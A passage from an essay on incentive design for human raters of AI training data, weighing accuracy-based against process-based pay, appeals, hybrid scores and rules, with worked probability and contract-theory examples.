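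Raters may suspect that a teaching review counts even when they are told it doesn't. Holmström points out that people want to impress their superiors, so a performance indicator can have a strong effect with only a small bonus attached. If the same reviewer gives advice and decides who stays on a project, raters will probably treat the advice as part of the test. The separation between teaching and evaluation would be more convincing if different people did the two jobs.

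### Appeals after a bad score

With a right of appeal, an employer gathers more information only when a score is bad. Holmstrom shows that such a check still adds information about effort, and it can be much cheaper than checking everyone.

Suppose an employer drops raters who get 14 or fewer right out of 25 verified two-option questions. A rater who guesses has a 79% chance of failing, and a careful rater who is right 80% of the time has a 0.6% chance. If 950 of 1,000 raters are careful and 50 guess, about 39 guessers and 5 careful raters will fail. Reading the records of those 44 people before dropping anyone could let the employer keep most of the careful ones, and would take far less work than reading all 1,000.

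If the employer repeats the test every week and allows no appeals, a careful rater has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 50 weeks.

To limit outcome bias in appeals, the employer could mix in some records from raters who passed, without telling reviewers which are which. But appeals can correct only undeserved failures, because raters who pass by luck have no reason to appeal.

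### Trust and turnover

Ouchi argues that close monitoring offends people's sense of autonomy, so they do only what the rules require and then need even closer supervision. He doesn't measure this effect, but it is consistent with the research on distrust that Patil and colleagues cite. Turnover is another concern. In the tournament, more people dropped out of the process group than the outcome group. Neither Ouchi's argument nor the tournament result shows how many AI raters would quit because of reviews of their work.

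Paying mainly for accuracy can also affect who stays. *Monitoring and Incentives in Sales Organizations*, a theoretical paper, assumes that salespeople who tolerate risk can command higher wages, so they are worth hiring mainly for firms that rely on incentive pay. The paper doesn't discuss raters, but a large accuracy bonus could similarly favour raters who can afford a month of low pay, who won't necessarily be the best judges.

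### Is a simple scheme good enough?

A second score can be informative and still add very little. In Holmström's model of steady pay, the best share of the value of extra effort to pass on to a worker is

1 / (1 + rcV),

where r is how much she dislikes risk, c is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome and V is the variance of her score. Suppose the best share is 50% when the employer uses only the 25 verified items. It is then 80% with only the 100 reviewed rationales, and 83% with the best mix of the two. If the burden of effort rises with its square, the total gain to rater and employer is proportional to this share. Adding the verified items to the process score therefore increases the gain by only about 4%, which may not cover the cost of verifying them.

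Employers can also use a second measure while keeping the pay formula simple. Holmstrom shows that, under fairly mild conditions, sorting the measure's results into two categories can be better than ignoring the measure. For example, a reviewer could mark a month's rationales as acceptable or not, instead of giving a score out of 100 that looks more precise than it is.

Patil and colleagues warn that hybrid systems, which hold people accountable for both process and outcome, can combine the worst effects of each. They cite research on teams in which members who had both individual and group rewards concentrated on one and neglected the other. Conflicting goals can also make people deliberate for too long. Tetlock and Mellers add that people who are held accountable for their method may spend their energy convincing superiors that they are rigorous.

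Flexible weights can cause disputes. According to a summary on the Management And Accounting Web, an international retail bank let supervisors use their own judgment to combine many measures into a bonus. The supervisors ignored some measures, brought in other factors and changed the criteria from one period to the next. Employees complained of favouritism, and the bank eventually abandoned the system. An AI developer could avoid some of these problems by announcing the weights in advance and keeping them the same for every rater on a task.

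The best argument for a hybrid is that each score limits how much a rater can gain by manipulating the other. In the polishing example, the verified items hardly made the score more precise, but without them a rater earned 6 points for an hour of polishing and 4 for an hour of checking. The 4% figure doesn't include this benefit because it was calculated as if nobody polishes.

An employer can also use information about both accuracy and method without combining them into one score. *Monitoring and Incentives in Sales Organizations* analyses a firm that monitors one kind of effort and uses incentive pay for another. Holmström argues that rules often replace bonuses inside firms. An AI developer could require raters to open a source before they judge a factual claim, and pay a bonus only for accuracy. Raters would gain nothing by polishing their reasons, although some might open a source without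 reading it.
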